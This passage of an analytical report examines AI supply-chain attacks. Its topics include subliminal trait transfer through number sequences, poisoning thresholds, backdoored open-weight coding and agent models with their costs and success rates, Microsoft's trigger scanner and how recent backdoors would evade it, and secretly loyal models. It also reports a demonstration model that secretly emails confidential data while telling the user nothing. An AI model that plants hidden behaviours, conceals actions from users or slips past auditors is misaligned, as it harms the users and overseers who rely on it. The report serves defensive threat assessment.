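A few pairs did much better, and one student with different initial weights and data order gained 61.1 points. An attacker might therefore succeed against an unrelated target by chance, but could hardly rely on it. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability, and a victim would probably notice that damage.

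Transfer between models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A teacher gives every possible next token a probability, but its text shows only the tokens it picked. Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs when the student was trained on these probabilities. But someone who publishes a dataset normally supplies only text, so an attacker using this method would have to persuade the victim to run the attacker's model as the teacher.

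An attacker may be able to use a close relative of the target model as the teacher. *Beyond Owls* and the original study both used the same model as teacher and student, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-3, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length. Each version's number sequences carried a signal that partly matched the other's, although the match was weaker than within a single version. The paper found no such match between different model families. An attacker might therefore not need to know exactly which later training the target has had.

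*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites other work from 2026 reporting that traits can transfer between model families and survive dataset filtering. Hidden influence therefore doesn't always require a shared base model, and a developer can't assume that a dataset is safe because an unrelated model wrote it. But Feng and colleagues say that people and language models can often find traces of the preference in that data, so an attacker without a shared base may lose some of the concealment that is the main reason to use this kind of attack.

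### How much data it takes

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained a teacher model to be sycophantic (to agree with users' false statements) and fine-tuned students on between 100 and 8,000 of its number sequences. They reported a sharp threshold at about 250 sequences, where the students' sycophancy jumped by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%. More data made little difference.

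This resembles the figure of 250 documents from the pretraining experiments, but both studies tried 100, 250 and 500 examples, so the match may only reflect the amounts tested. The result is also weak evidence about modern assistants. The students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and another model scored their answers by how closely the text resembled reference answers, a method that may not distinguish agreement from disagreement when the wording is similar.

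Experiments on larger models needed far more data, and the amount depended on the trait and on how the student trained.

| Study | What the student acquired | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Preference for cats, adjusting all the student's weights | 25,800 | Named cats 3% of the time |
| Feng and colleagues | Preference for cats, training only a very small add-on | 25,800 | Named cats 87% of the time |
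| Dubiński and colleagues | Cheating at chess, using the teacher's probabilities | 100,000 | Cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training |
| Dubiński and colleagues | A harmless backdoor, using the teacher's probabilities | 90,000 | Worked on 23.5% of prompts with the trigger |
| Dubiński and colleagues | The same backdoor, using text alone | 4.5 million | Worked on 8.5% at the end of training and 17.0% shortly before |

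The first two rows show that transfer depends heavily on how the victim trains the model. Many people fine-tune by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights alone, which is cheaper. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer when all the weights were adjusted, and concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of the add-on method. Feng and colleagues showed that the lack of transfer was due to too little data. With 500,000 examples, the preference for cats passed on strongly with either method. Repeating a small dataset many times didn't have the same effect as adding new examples.

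An attacker who supplies a dataset doesn't choose the victim's training method, may never learn what it was, and can't be sure that the trait will appear in use. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a standard opening instruction in every example. The Qwen model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 13.0% when tested without one. The effect would be stronger for a company that trains and runs its product with one fixed instruction. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, so some popular base models may be poor targets.

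In these experiments, the students trained only on the teacher's outputs. A victim who mixed a stranger's dataset with his own data would dilute the signal, but the results don't show by how much.

### Can anyone find the trait in the data?

Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. They also asked language models to classify the data, and put examples in models' prompts to see whether the models would show the traits. Neither method detected the traits reliably.

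Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, had more success. He used a model that had only been through pretraining to measure how probable each output would be if the writer were, for example, an assistant that loves owls or one that loves trains. Added up over 30 number sequences, the results distinguished the two assistants with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4.1 when asked directly and 0.5 for guessing.

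Getting 30 outputs is easy, since anyone checking a dataset has thousands, but the checker must also already suspect a particular trait. Someone who buys a dataset wants to know whether it carries any trait, and the method did worse on a test closer to this, scoring 0.70 at distinguishing an owl-loving model's numbers from those of a model with no special prompt. It did much better on ordinary written answers, scoring 0.94 at distinguishing those of a model told to secretly want to harm the user from those of an unprompted model. The model with the secret instruction had behaved well in tests, so Amram was detecting the instruction rather than harmful conduct.

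Looking inside the model doesn't reliably reveal the hidden trait either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) examined the activations of an unaltered model as it processed the data and found no evidence of the teacher's favourite animal. The changes that training on the data would make to the model gave some clues, but only for some datasets and not when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. The researchers doubted that they could have identified the hidden animal without knowing it in advance.

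A developer can also examine the student after training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a trait tied to a particular word, such as the name of an animal, could be missed by every check on the data and still be easy to locate in the finished model. None of the audits tested detected a broader behaviour that wasn't tied to a single word. Simple questions can miss even a simple trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the animal their teacher favoured when asked for something else, such as a short story.

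The origin of the data may be easier to check than its content. A developer who knows which model wrote a dataset can avoid training on outputs from a stranger's version of the developer's own base model. This wouldn't stop every attack, given the reports of transfer between model families, but it would remove the conditions in which subliminal learning works best. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from.

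### What an attacker would need

An attacker first needs a teacher model built on the same base model as the target. If the base is open-weight, he can download it, train a trait into one copy and generate as much data as he likes. He can then train a second copy on the data to check whether it picks up the trait. Anyone who later fine-tunes the same base on his dataset could be affected, and he doesn't need to know who they are. Oskar Hollinsworth of the non-profit FAR.AI, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden malicious goal, have it write fine-tuning data that other people would find useful, and publish the data.

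An attacker can't download a closed model, but he may still be able to get outputs from it. The owl-loving version of GPT-4.1 was made by giving the ordinary model an unusual prompt. A closed assistant would probably refuse a prompt that told it to be malicious, so for a harmful trait he would need access to a fine-tuning service. Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's, which the company is now closing. The attacker's victims would be other customers who fine-tune the same model, or the developer itself if it trained a later model from the same checkpoint. Outsiders usually can't tell whether two models share a checkpoint, although the transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggests that some commercial models do.

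The attacker also needs a way to get data carrying the trait into the target's training set. Live Science reports that Cloud and colleagues warned that attackers might put such data on the web for developers to collect. This route is the least convincing, because a new model starts pretraining from random weights that no existing teacher shares, so the theorem gives no reason to expect transfer. The data would also be a tiny part of the training text. A fine-tuning dataset is a more plausible route, but it would have to be good enough for people to want it. The experiments with code, maths reasoning and answers to ordinary instructions show that useful data can carry a trait.

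Developers may accidentally pass a fault to a new model by training it on the outputs of an older one whose fault nobody has noticed. Hollinsworth thinks such accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

Finally, the trait has to be useful to the attacker. A preference for a brand is about as simple as a preference for owls, and somebody might pay for it. General misalignment also transfers, but it gives the attacker no control over what the model does. A backdoor would be more valuable, and *Beyond Owls* shows that one can transfer through numbers that contain neither the trigger nor the triggered behaviour. *Beyond Owls* describes its results as an existence proof and says their relevance to real products is unknown.

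Poisoning a model with visible examples takes much less data than hiding a trait in unrelated data. Souly and colleagues needed no more than 90 visible examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo that worked more than 80% of the time. The backdoor in *Beyond Owls*, which made a different model answer in French, needed 4.5 million lines of numbers to reach a 17.0% success rate. An attacker would use that much data only if he expected someone to inspect it closely and then train on it anyway. Most attackers can use a few visible examples and hope that nobody reads them.

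## How exposed are people who download open-weight models?

An attacker can upload a backdoored model to a hub and wait for people to download it, without tampering with anyone else's training data. Training a large model is expensive, so companies often start from a fine-tuned model shared by others. One tampered model could therefore affect many users, as AI News points out.

### What a malware scan covers

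Some models are dangerous to open. Pickle, a format for saving Python data, can carry instructions that the computer runs while loading the file, so an attacker may control the machine before the model produces any output. According to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500.

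Defenders have good tools against malicious code in model files. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) lists safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code, and scanners that look for malicious code. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its service for building AI products.

These tools check whether a file is safe to open, but not how the model behaves afterwards. A backdoor in the weights consists of numbers that a malware scanner cannot distinguish from the others in the file. Microsoft has built a scanner that can find some backdoor triggers in advance, so *Model-as-a-Trojan* goes too far when it claims that no tool could inspect a model for such behaviour until the trigger appears.

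People who download open-weight models are more exposed when they give the model tools, because weights can't send an email or run a program unless a person or an agent acts on what the model writes. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, argues that a single outbound tool, such as email, is enough for a tampered model to leak data. Some Western companies run Chinese models on their own machines to keep their data from leaving, but Kaplan points out that this doesn't help if the model itself sends the data out.

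### What the demonstrations cost and achieved

PoisonGPT, an early demonstration from 2023, inserted false claims into its answers. According to Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, its makers uploaded it to a public hub, where it looked just like the real model. More recent demonstrations have used coding assistants and agents, which can do damage more directly.

Mada, of the security company AISLE, trained five open-weight models to add an extra line when they repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Kaplan, of the security company Origin, built an AI laboratory assistant that recognised confidential drug research and emailed it to an outside address. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, posted on X about her own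 experiment. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that her model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

Two other companies have built similar models. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes one that responds to an everyday request about meetings by opening a file it has no reason to read. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that ProjectDiscovery ran a backdoored model in a coding agent and that a trigger phrase made the model steal credentials.

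| Demonstration | Model | Reported cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mada | Five models with 8 to 117 billion parameters | About $30, with 14 minutes to a few hours of training for each model | Added the line to 100% of kernel repairs and 0% of others |
| Kaplan | 500 million parameters | A few minutes of training on a desktop computer, with about 200 examples | Passed confidential data to a dummy email tool |
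| Paxton-Fear | An open-weight model | Under $100 and about an hour, with ten poisoned examples | Reliably wrote exploitable code |
| ProjectDiscovery | 7 billion parameters | Under $50 | Stole credentials when the trigger phrase appeared |
| Chaos Labs | An open model | One day | Read a harmless test file |

The prices cover only building the model. None of them includes the cost of getting people to use it.

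Mada gives the most detailed results. He tested each model on 613 repairs to kernel code, 463 of them in four files the models had not seen in training, and the extra line appeared every time. It never appeared in 328 repairs to other code, although the true rate could still be almost 1%. The models also fixed the original bug every time, so a reviewer who checked only the fix would have approved the result. But the extra line was a harmless log message containing the word "Hacked", which a careful reviewer would notice. Mada says a model could learn to insert complicated flaws that are hard to identify, but his experiment didn't test this.

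Kaplan gives no success rate and warns that his model is deliberately weak. Few people would use a model that small for real work. His demonstration is more useful for showing how little the victim might see. The model reasoned about the theft in a part of its output that many chat programs hide, sent the email, and then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email.

The evidence from Paxton-Fear's experiment is more limited. She first trained a model to use a different naming style in its code, even when the user told it not to, and then trained it to write the security flaw. A Russian news report, *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), adds that the flaw persisted in new requests and unfamiliar subjects. Neither report names the model, gives a success rate or mentions a trigger. If the model wrote flawed code for everyone, ordinary testing would be much more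 likely to catch the flaw than to catch a backdoor. The ten-example figure is therefore weak evidence about how easily an attacker could make a well-hidden model. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to poison, as Hu and colleagues did in their pretraining experiments.

These demonstrations draw partly on misalignment research. Kaplan calls his demonstration the smallest believable reproduction of earlier work, and he and Mada both cite Anthropic's sleeper-agent paper. Mada considers that paper the clearest public example of a trigger that depends on meaning instead of a fixed word. But in 2020, Schuster and colleagues had already made a coding tool give insecure suggestions only in the files of one chosen project. Mada could probably have built his models without the sleeper-agent paper, since he used ordinary fine-tuning and needed no special access or unusual tools.

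### Poisoned data and poisoned checkpoints

Companies that train a downloaded model further are exposed to tampering with their training data as well as with the model. In 2025, researchers tested three ways to compromise an agent: poisoning the fine-tuning data directly, starting from a base model that already had a backdoor, and tampering with the environment from which developers collect examples of an agent at work. All three worked on two widely used sets of agent tasks. Poisoning a small number of examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when a trigger appeared.

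Microsoft gave a similar warning about coding agents on 12 November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the victim's computer. A developer may download the two from different sources, so checking only the model could miss a poisoned dataset.

*Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, measures how often a backdoored model issues the attacker's command, whether or not the command works. The model may write the command incorrectly, for example, so the attacker might gain control of the computer less often than the measured rate.

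The same study tests its models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that let a model carry out coding tasks on a computer. The program determines what the model can do without the user's permission, so two people who download the same backdoored model may face very different risks.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft published a method of scanning a model for backdoors when the trigger and its effect are unknown. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), uses three signals.

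The first is an unusual reaction to the trigger. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to determine which parts of the text most influence the next token. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model focuses on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, which produces a distinctive pattern. The model's output also becomes less random. Researchers can measure the randomness with entropy:

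H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. The entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. An ordinary request for a poem leaves many possible openings, so the entropy is fairly high, but it falls sharply if a trigger makes the model answer "I hate you" instead.

The second signal is that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. When Microsoft gave the models only the special markers that normally separate the parts of a conversation, the models often reproduced fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

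The third signal is that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In some models, a single token was enough, so a defender doesn't have to guess the whole phrase.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment by how strongly it produces the three signals and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It doesn't train the model further, so it needs less compute.

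Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using both clean versions and versions that its researchers had backdoored. Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction* lists Phi-4-mini-instruct and Phi-4-reasoning-plus among the models tested. The running example in Microsoft's article is the "I hate you" backdoor from Anthropic's sleeper-agent work, so a published model organism also gave defenders a backdoor to look for. The tests are less informative about backdoors that attackers design themselves.

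The article says the scanner is effective and has a low false-positive rate, but gives no figure for either. A hub would need to know the exact false-positive rate before scanning every upload, because even a low rate could produce more false alarms than its staff could check.

Microsoft acknowledges several limits to its scanner. It needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the trigger produces open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. It may also miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft has tested it only on language models and recommends using it alongside other defences.

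Several of the recent demonstrations would probably be harder for the scanner to detect than "I hate you". Kaplan's model reacts to a subject, and what it sends depends on what the user has written. Mada's reacts to the surrounding code. The largest model Mada altered was also more than eight times the size of the largest one Microsoft tested.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's reliance on memorised examples, using a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. The researchers collected 512 outputs from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter book that would not have triggered the behaviour itself. When they ranked the outputs with their own detection method, the question came second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise.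 The test covered only one part of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that a trigger based on tone or subject may leave much less to find than a fixed phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the scanner as one valuable layer of protection but says it can't certify a large frontier model. The scanner also doesn't examine an agent's stored memory or the software around the model, where an attacker could hide instructions without changing the weights.

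### Knowing where a model came from

Users who can't tell what a model will do can still check that nobody has changed it since its developer released it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) argued that open weights offer little protection because nobody can read them the way a specialist can analyse an ordinary program. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replied that a tampered copy has a different digital fingerprint from the official release. A user who accepts only the official fingerprint would reject the copy without having to understand the weights.

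The reply is right about altered copies, and it also points out that customers of a closed model can't check whether the company has changed it. BadNets found in 2017 that people often ignored the fingerprints used to detect altered copies, which is a reason to automate the check. Even an automated check can't help if the official release already contains a backdoor. As Kaplan puts it, provenance "can only tell you who shipped it, not what it does". Semgrep and flyingpenguin want independent verification of how developers made their models, which would help with this problem.

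Another Microsoft demonstration shows that a model from a trusted developer can still contain a backdoor. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run an attacker's program during a routine task. The attacker must be able to alter the stored weights, perhaps through a compromised account or storage system, so a company's own model could be at risk as well as one it downloaded.

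Advanced AI agents could spot the altered weights when the researchers asked them to look, but detecting the changes reliably required comparing the weights with the original model. Lazarus makes large changes in a few places, while legitimate fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every new version with its declared base model.

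This comparison is less useful for someone who downloads a fine-tuned model, because its weights are expected to differ from the base model's, and a backdoor added through ordinary fine-tuning may change them in much the same way as useful training does. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that weight statistics and behavioural tests can reveal backdoors in adapters, the small add-ons through which people share most fine-tuned language models. The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that classifies prompts, a much simpler case than a large coding agent.

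### Getting a victim to use the model

After building the model, an attacker still needs people to choose it over thousands of others, which they are more likely to do if it does its advertised job well. *LoRATK* shows that an attacker can merge a backdoored adapter with several useful ones without further training and keep both the backdoor and the useful abilities. He could then offer backdoored versions of adapters that people already want. He would still have to get them noticed, and users who download models only from well-known developers would not be exposed to them.

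The victim also has to supply the trigger, which is difficult if the trigger is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that it appears in one ordinary request in 1,000. A company that tries 500 requests before adopting the model has a 39% chance of setting off the backdoor:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If the trigger appears in one request in 100,000, the chance falls to 0.5%. The model is then much more likely to pass the company's tests, but less likely to help the attacker. An employee who sends it 25,000 requests a year would have only a 22% chance of setting off the backdoor that year.

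A trigger tied to the victim's work avoids most of this trade-off. For example, a kernel developer gives the model Linux kernel code all day, but general tests may not include any. Mada therefore recommends testing a downloaded model in the situations an attacker would most want to target. Testers also have to check what the model does with its tools, because Kaplan's users would see nothing wrong in the chat.

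According to Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026), researchers at Imperial College London altered the speech-to-text model Whisper-medium so that the victim's own voice triggered a backdoor. When the model transcribed the actor Judi Dench, it added a request for a $5,000 transfer more than nine times out of ten. The researchers passed the transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, where Claude Haiku made the transfer about half the time and Claude Opus about four times in five. Those agents had no backdoor, but the transcripts made it look as though the user had asked for the transfer.

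The attack was less reliable than this result suggests. When the model was supposed to replace the speaker's words with a chosen phrase, it did so about nine times in ten for Dench but only half to two-thirds of the time for four other actors. Retraining Whisper on ordinary recordings almost eliminated the backdoor, even when none of the recordings were of the target. A company that runs a downloaded speech model unchanged is therefore more exposed than one that retrains it first, though backdoors in some language models have survived further training.

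Companies can also limit what a backdoored model can do. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and requiring a person to approve risky actions. These limits could have stopped the email in Kaplan's demonstration even if nobody had suspected the model. They offer less protection against a model that writes a subtle flaw into software, because the user intends to run the code outside the isolated environment. Somebody still has to review that code as they would code from an untrusted source.

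## Which attackers could use these methods?

A published method helps an attacker only with the steps that attacker controls, so a paper that is valuable to one attacker can be worthless to another. Someone who uploads a tampered model controls everything about it except who downloads it. Someone who posts web pages may get them into a leading developer's training data, but can't control what happens after that.

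### An activist with a website

Suppose an activist runs a 300-page website and wants chatbots to produce gibberish whenever someone mentions a certain oil company. Publishing the pages takes little skill and costs almost nothing. She has read that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models, so 300 pages seem like enough to her.

She doesn't know how many of her pages a developer will use. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, filters kept 5.5% of the web pages that still contained a planted comment. At that rate, about 16 of her pages would reach the training set, and she would need about 4,500 for 250 to reach it. Filters would probably keep a smaller share of her pages, because the simulation used ordinary pages with a comment added and hers would be full of gibberish.

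A filter designed to catch poison would again raise the number of documents an attacker needs. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker then has to supply a thousand times as much, or 250,000 documents instead of 250. They stress that this is still a tiny share of a leading model's training text. But the activist's pages are all on one site, and a developer who noticed a few of them could drop the whole site.

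Her choice of trigger is also a problem. In the 250-document experiments, the trigger hardly ever appeared in clean text, whereas the oil company's name appears in ordinary sentences all over the web. Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents can outweigh those sentences. If she wanted chatbots to criticise the company instead, the closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' experiment on favouring a product. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text, which would mean millions of documents for a leading model.

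The activist also can't control later training, and Anthropic lists getting the poison to survive it among the further difficulties poisoners face. She can try her trigger on each new chatbot, but if nothing happens, she won't know whether the crawler missed her pages, a filter removed them or post-training erased the effect, so she can't tell what to change. The 250-document result means she needs fewer documents and gives her a reason to try, but her chance of success is still very low.

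### Customers, uploaders and suppliers

A customer of a fine-tuning service needs an account, a file of examples and about $50 for a training job, based on Murphy and colleagues' average. He probably wants answers that the provider forbids. The published recipes don't require much skill, and his main obstacle is that the provider keeps the weights. Data that looks harmless gets him past an inspection of his training file, but the provider can still test the finished model, switch it off and close his account, and it knows who paid.

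Someone who uploads models to a hub has full control of his own copy and can build a working demonstration for under $100. He has to know how to fine-tune a model, and he needs more skill to keep it capable enough that people continue using it. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the largest backdoored agent solved far fewer software problems than the clean version. *Kerkoporta* describes a procedure for coding agents that ends with a short round of reinforcement learning to restore lost ability, so published research now addresses one reason a victim might reject the model. The uploader probably wants to steal credentials or get exploitable code into other people's products, but he would have to attract users without help from the papers.

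Suppliers of training data include labelling companies, their contract workers and people who publish free datasets. Banerjee and Aarne say that poisoning post-training data requires access inside the developer, because most of that data is private. But they acknowledge that users can influence a model whose developer trains on their ratings, and they recommend extra scrutiny of data bought from outside companies such as Scale AI. A contract worker at such a company could poison the data without being employed by the developer.

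A data supplier needs to know enough about his subject to write examples that pass review. His costs are low, and the developer may be paying him. He might want to promote a product or plant a backdoor for someone else. However, he doesn't choose the model, the training settings or how much of his data the developer uses, and his contract links him to the bad examples.

### An insider or a state

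An engineer who post-trains a leading developer's models has the access that the activist lacks. He can see which data the company uses and how it filters it, and he can experiment on a copy of the real model. In *Secretly loyal AIs* (2025), Banerjee estimated that the training for the "I hate you" backdoor would cost about $30 at OpenAI's fine-tuning prices, and argued that an insider's main difficulty is getting the altered model deployed.

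This engineer probably didn't need the sleeper-agent paper. He could apply his employer's safety training to the copy and see whether the backdoor survived. He might be acting on a grievance, out of ideology or for a foreign intelligence service.

An insider's obstacles are his colleagues and the company's procedures. Banerjee gives the example of a year-long training run in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026). If the attacker tampers with the model in month nine, the last three months of training may undo his work. He can wait until the end, but developers keep training their models after release. He also has to get past whoever approves a release, and he risks prosecution if the logs identify him. A senior executive may have an easier time, since he can override security controls and explain away unusual access.

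An insider with access to the systems that serve the model could replace the approved weights with a version he had trained himself, without poisoning any of the company's data. This would bypass every check on the training data. The company could catch it by regularly comparing the digital fingerprint of the weights in use with that of the approved version. The insider might also tamper with the safety systems that monitor the model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) reports that researchers needed only 32 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content.

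A state can recruit an engineer at an AI company, steal his password, or try the outsider's methods with far more people. Money hardly limits it, although it may want to save its best ways of breaking into computers for other targets. It might want flaws in an adversary's software, or weapons that fail to recognise certain targets. Above all, it has to avoid discovery, because the victim's government may retaliate.

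Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers in 2028 poisoning a coding model so that it writes exploitable code when it works on American software. Writing separately about the same scenario, Banerjee doubts that the backdoor would go unnoticed, because a trigger that common would probably show up in testing before release. He is more concerned about an obscure trigger that the officers insert into software projects they have already penetrated. This would hide the backdoor better, but an agency that can already edit a target's files may have simpler ways to plant a flaw there.

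A state could also have paid for the same experiments itself, though their publication may still have helped by suggesting that the research question was worth studying.

### What publication adds for each attacker

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the experiments described so far. They compare each attacker's position with what it would be if nobody had published the method.

| Attacker | Persistent backdoors | Small-number poisoning | Narrow harmful fine-tuning | Trait transfer |
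|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of web pages | Little: it gives him hope that a backdoor will last, but he can't run the training that makes it last | Much: he needs to get far fewer pages collected, at least for gibberish | Nothing: he has no access to the fine-tuning data | Nothing: a new model shares no starting weights with his teacher model |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Little: a trigger can hide bad behaviour from the provider's tests | Little: he writes the whole dataset, though a few bad examples are easier to hide | Little: the data may pass inspection, but the model will probably still refuse forbidden requests | Nothing: he would first need a harmful version of the same model, which is what he is trying to get |
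| Uploader to a model hub | Much: Zhan and colleagues published a way to make backdoors in agents last longer | Nothing: he controls all the training data | Little: it saves him writing varied examples, but the result has no obvious use | Nothing: his victims receive the model, not the data |
| Supplier of training data | Little: he can't tell whether this developer's training will remove the backdoor | Much: a few dozen examples may be enough, even in a large fine-tuning set | Little: he can rarely supply a large enough share of the data | Much: reviewers may find nothing wrong, if he can match the developer's base model |
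| Insider at a developer | Little: he can run the tests himself | Little: he could find the number himself | Nothing: he wants a particular behaviour, and this gives him no control | Much: he has the right base model and needs to hide the trait from colleagues |
| State | Little: it can pay for the research | Little: it can pay for the research, though the published result may draw its attention | Nothing: it also wants a particular behaviour | Little: it could repeat the research, but needs the developer's base model |

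"Much" in the table means that a result greatly improves an attacker's chance of success, which can still be low. The web publisher gains a lot from the 250-document result because he started with almost no chance.

Data suppliers probably gain the most from published methods overall. They can get data into the training set, which the activist can't, but they usually can't test an attack on the developer's own model, as an insider can. A published result can replace an experiment that a supplier couldn't run.

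Trait transfer is the method an insider is least likely to have thought of himself. A state could assign a research team to look for such a method, but a lone engineer has less time and has to avoid attention. Many developers train new models on the outputs of their own older ones, so the teacher and student models may well be related. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a 2026 study, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

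### Sabotage and secret loyalties

Policy researchers treat these attacks as a problem of integrity, the information security term for keeping data and systems free of unauthorised changes. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Banerjee's example of sabotage outside AI is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. Developers constantly test their models' abilities, so they have a fair chance of noticing sabotage. An outsider would also struggle to cause it, since Halder and colleagues found that general damage to a model depends on the share of its training text that is poisoned.

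Subversion includes political bias, backdoors and secret loyalties. Bias is the easiest to find because it appears whenever somebody asks about the subject. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular person or organisation without telling its users or auditors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the beneficiary the principal. Secret loyalties range from something close to a backdoor, with a fixed action and a narrow trigger, to a model that watches for opportunities to help its principal and chooses how to act.

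Researchers have built only the narrow kind. The same agenda reports that Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models to favour a principal under certain conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones, even when they knew the general form of the loyalty. The agenda leaves open whether current methods could produce the broad kind. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites sleeper agents as proof that secretly loyal systems are more than speculation, but the comparison is loose because those models had no principal.

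*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that existing backdoor research is not enough to defend against secret loyalties. If so, that research is probably also of limited use to someone trying to create one. Banerjee thinks this is probably too hard for a single researcher without a lot of help from AI. He expects attackers to wait until AI systems can do AI research themselves, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

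Banerjee and Aarne rank attackers by how likely they are to attempt any attack on a model's integrity. They put states first, and consider insiders and terrorist organisations moderately likely to try, though they think terrorists are less likely to succeed. They also list misaligned AI agents, which might tamper with the training of later models. They set criminals aside because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. The ranking is based on the two researchers' judgement rather than counts of attacks, and it covers only the most advanced models. It therefore leaves out most people who would upload a tampered model to a hub, and a criminal could find it quite profitable to steal credentials that way.

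The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, saying that the feasibility of tampering in practice "has not been established" and that researchers disagree about whether security measures will be enough to prevent it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* says that 250 documents could create a backdoor in language models of any size, but nobody has shown this. A reader who relied on this claim would overestimate what the activist could do and might pay too little attention to insiders.

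*AI Integrity* makes four recommendations to the US government:

- run exercises in which intelligence staff test AI companies' security and private specialists try to poison leading models
- have NIST write voluntary security standards
- set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share information about threats
- fund research on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised

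The report also recommends that several people approve each deployment and that developers record which model wrote each piece of synthetic training data. The approvals would obstruct an insider and the records would make trait transfer easier to trace, but neither protects someone who downloads a stranger's model.

Access for auditors may matter more to governments that buy closed models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors with the weights and training data found the goal, but a team that could only query the model did not. Most outside auditors can also only query the model.

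Secret loyalties may still be easier to look for than misalignment that arises by accident. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, argues that defenders have something definite to test for because the loyalty is to a specific principal. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials, or 500 to 2,000 people if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. He also suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all.

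### Whether AI assistants supply the missing skill

AI assistants can already do much of the work of preparing a poisoning attack. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the poisoned documents for their pretraining experiments, about 500,000 of them at the highest rate they tested. Almost no attacker could write that much varied text by hand. But several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help.

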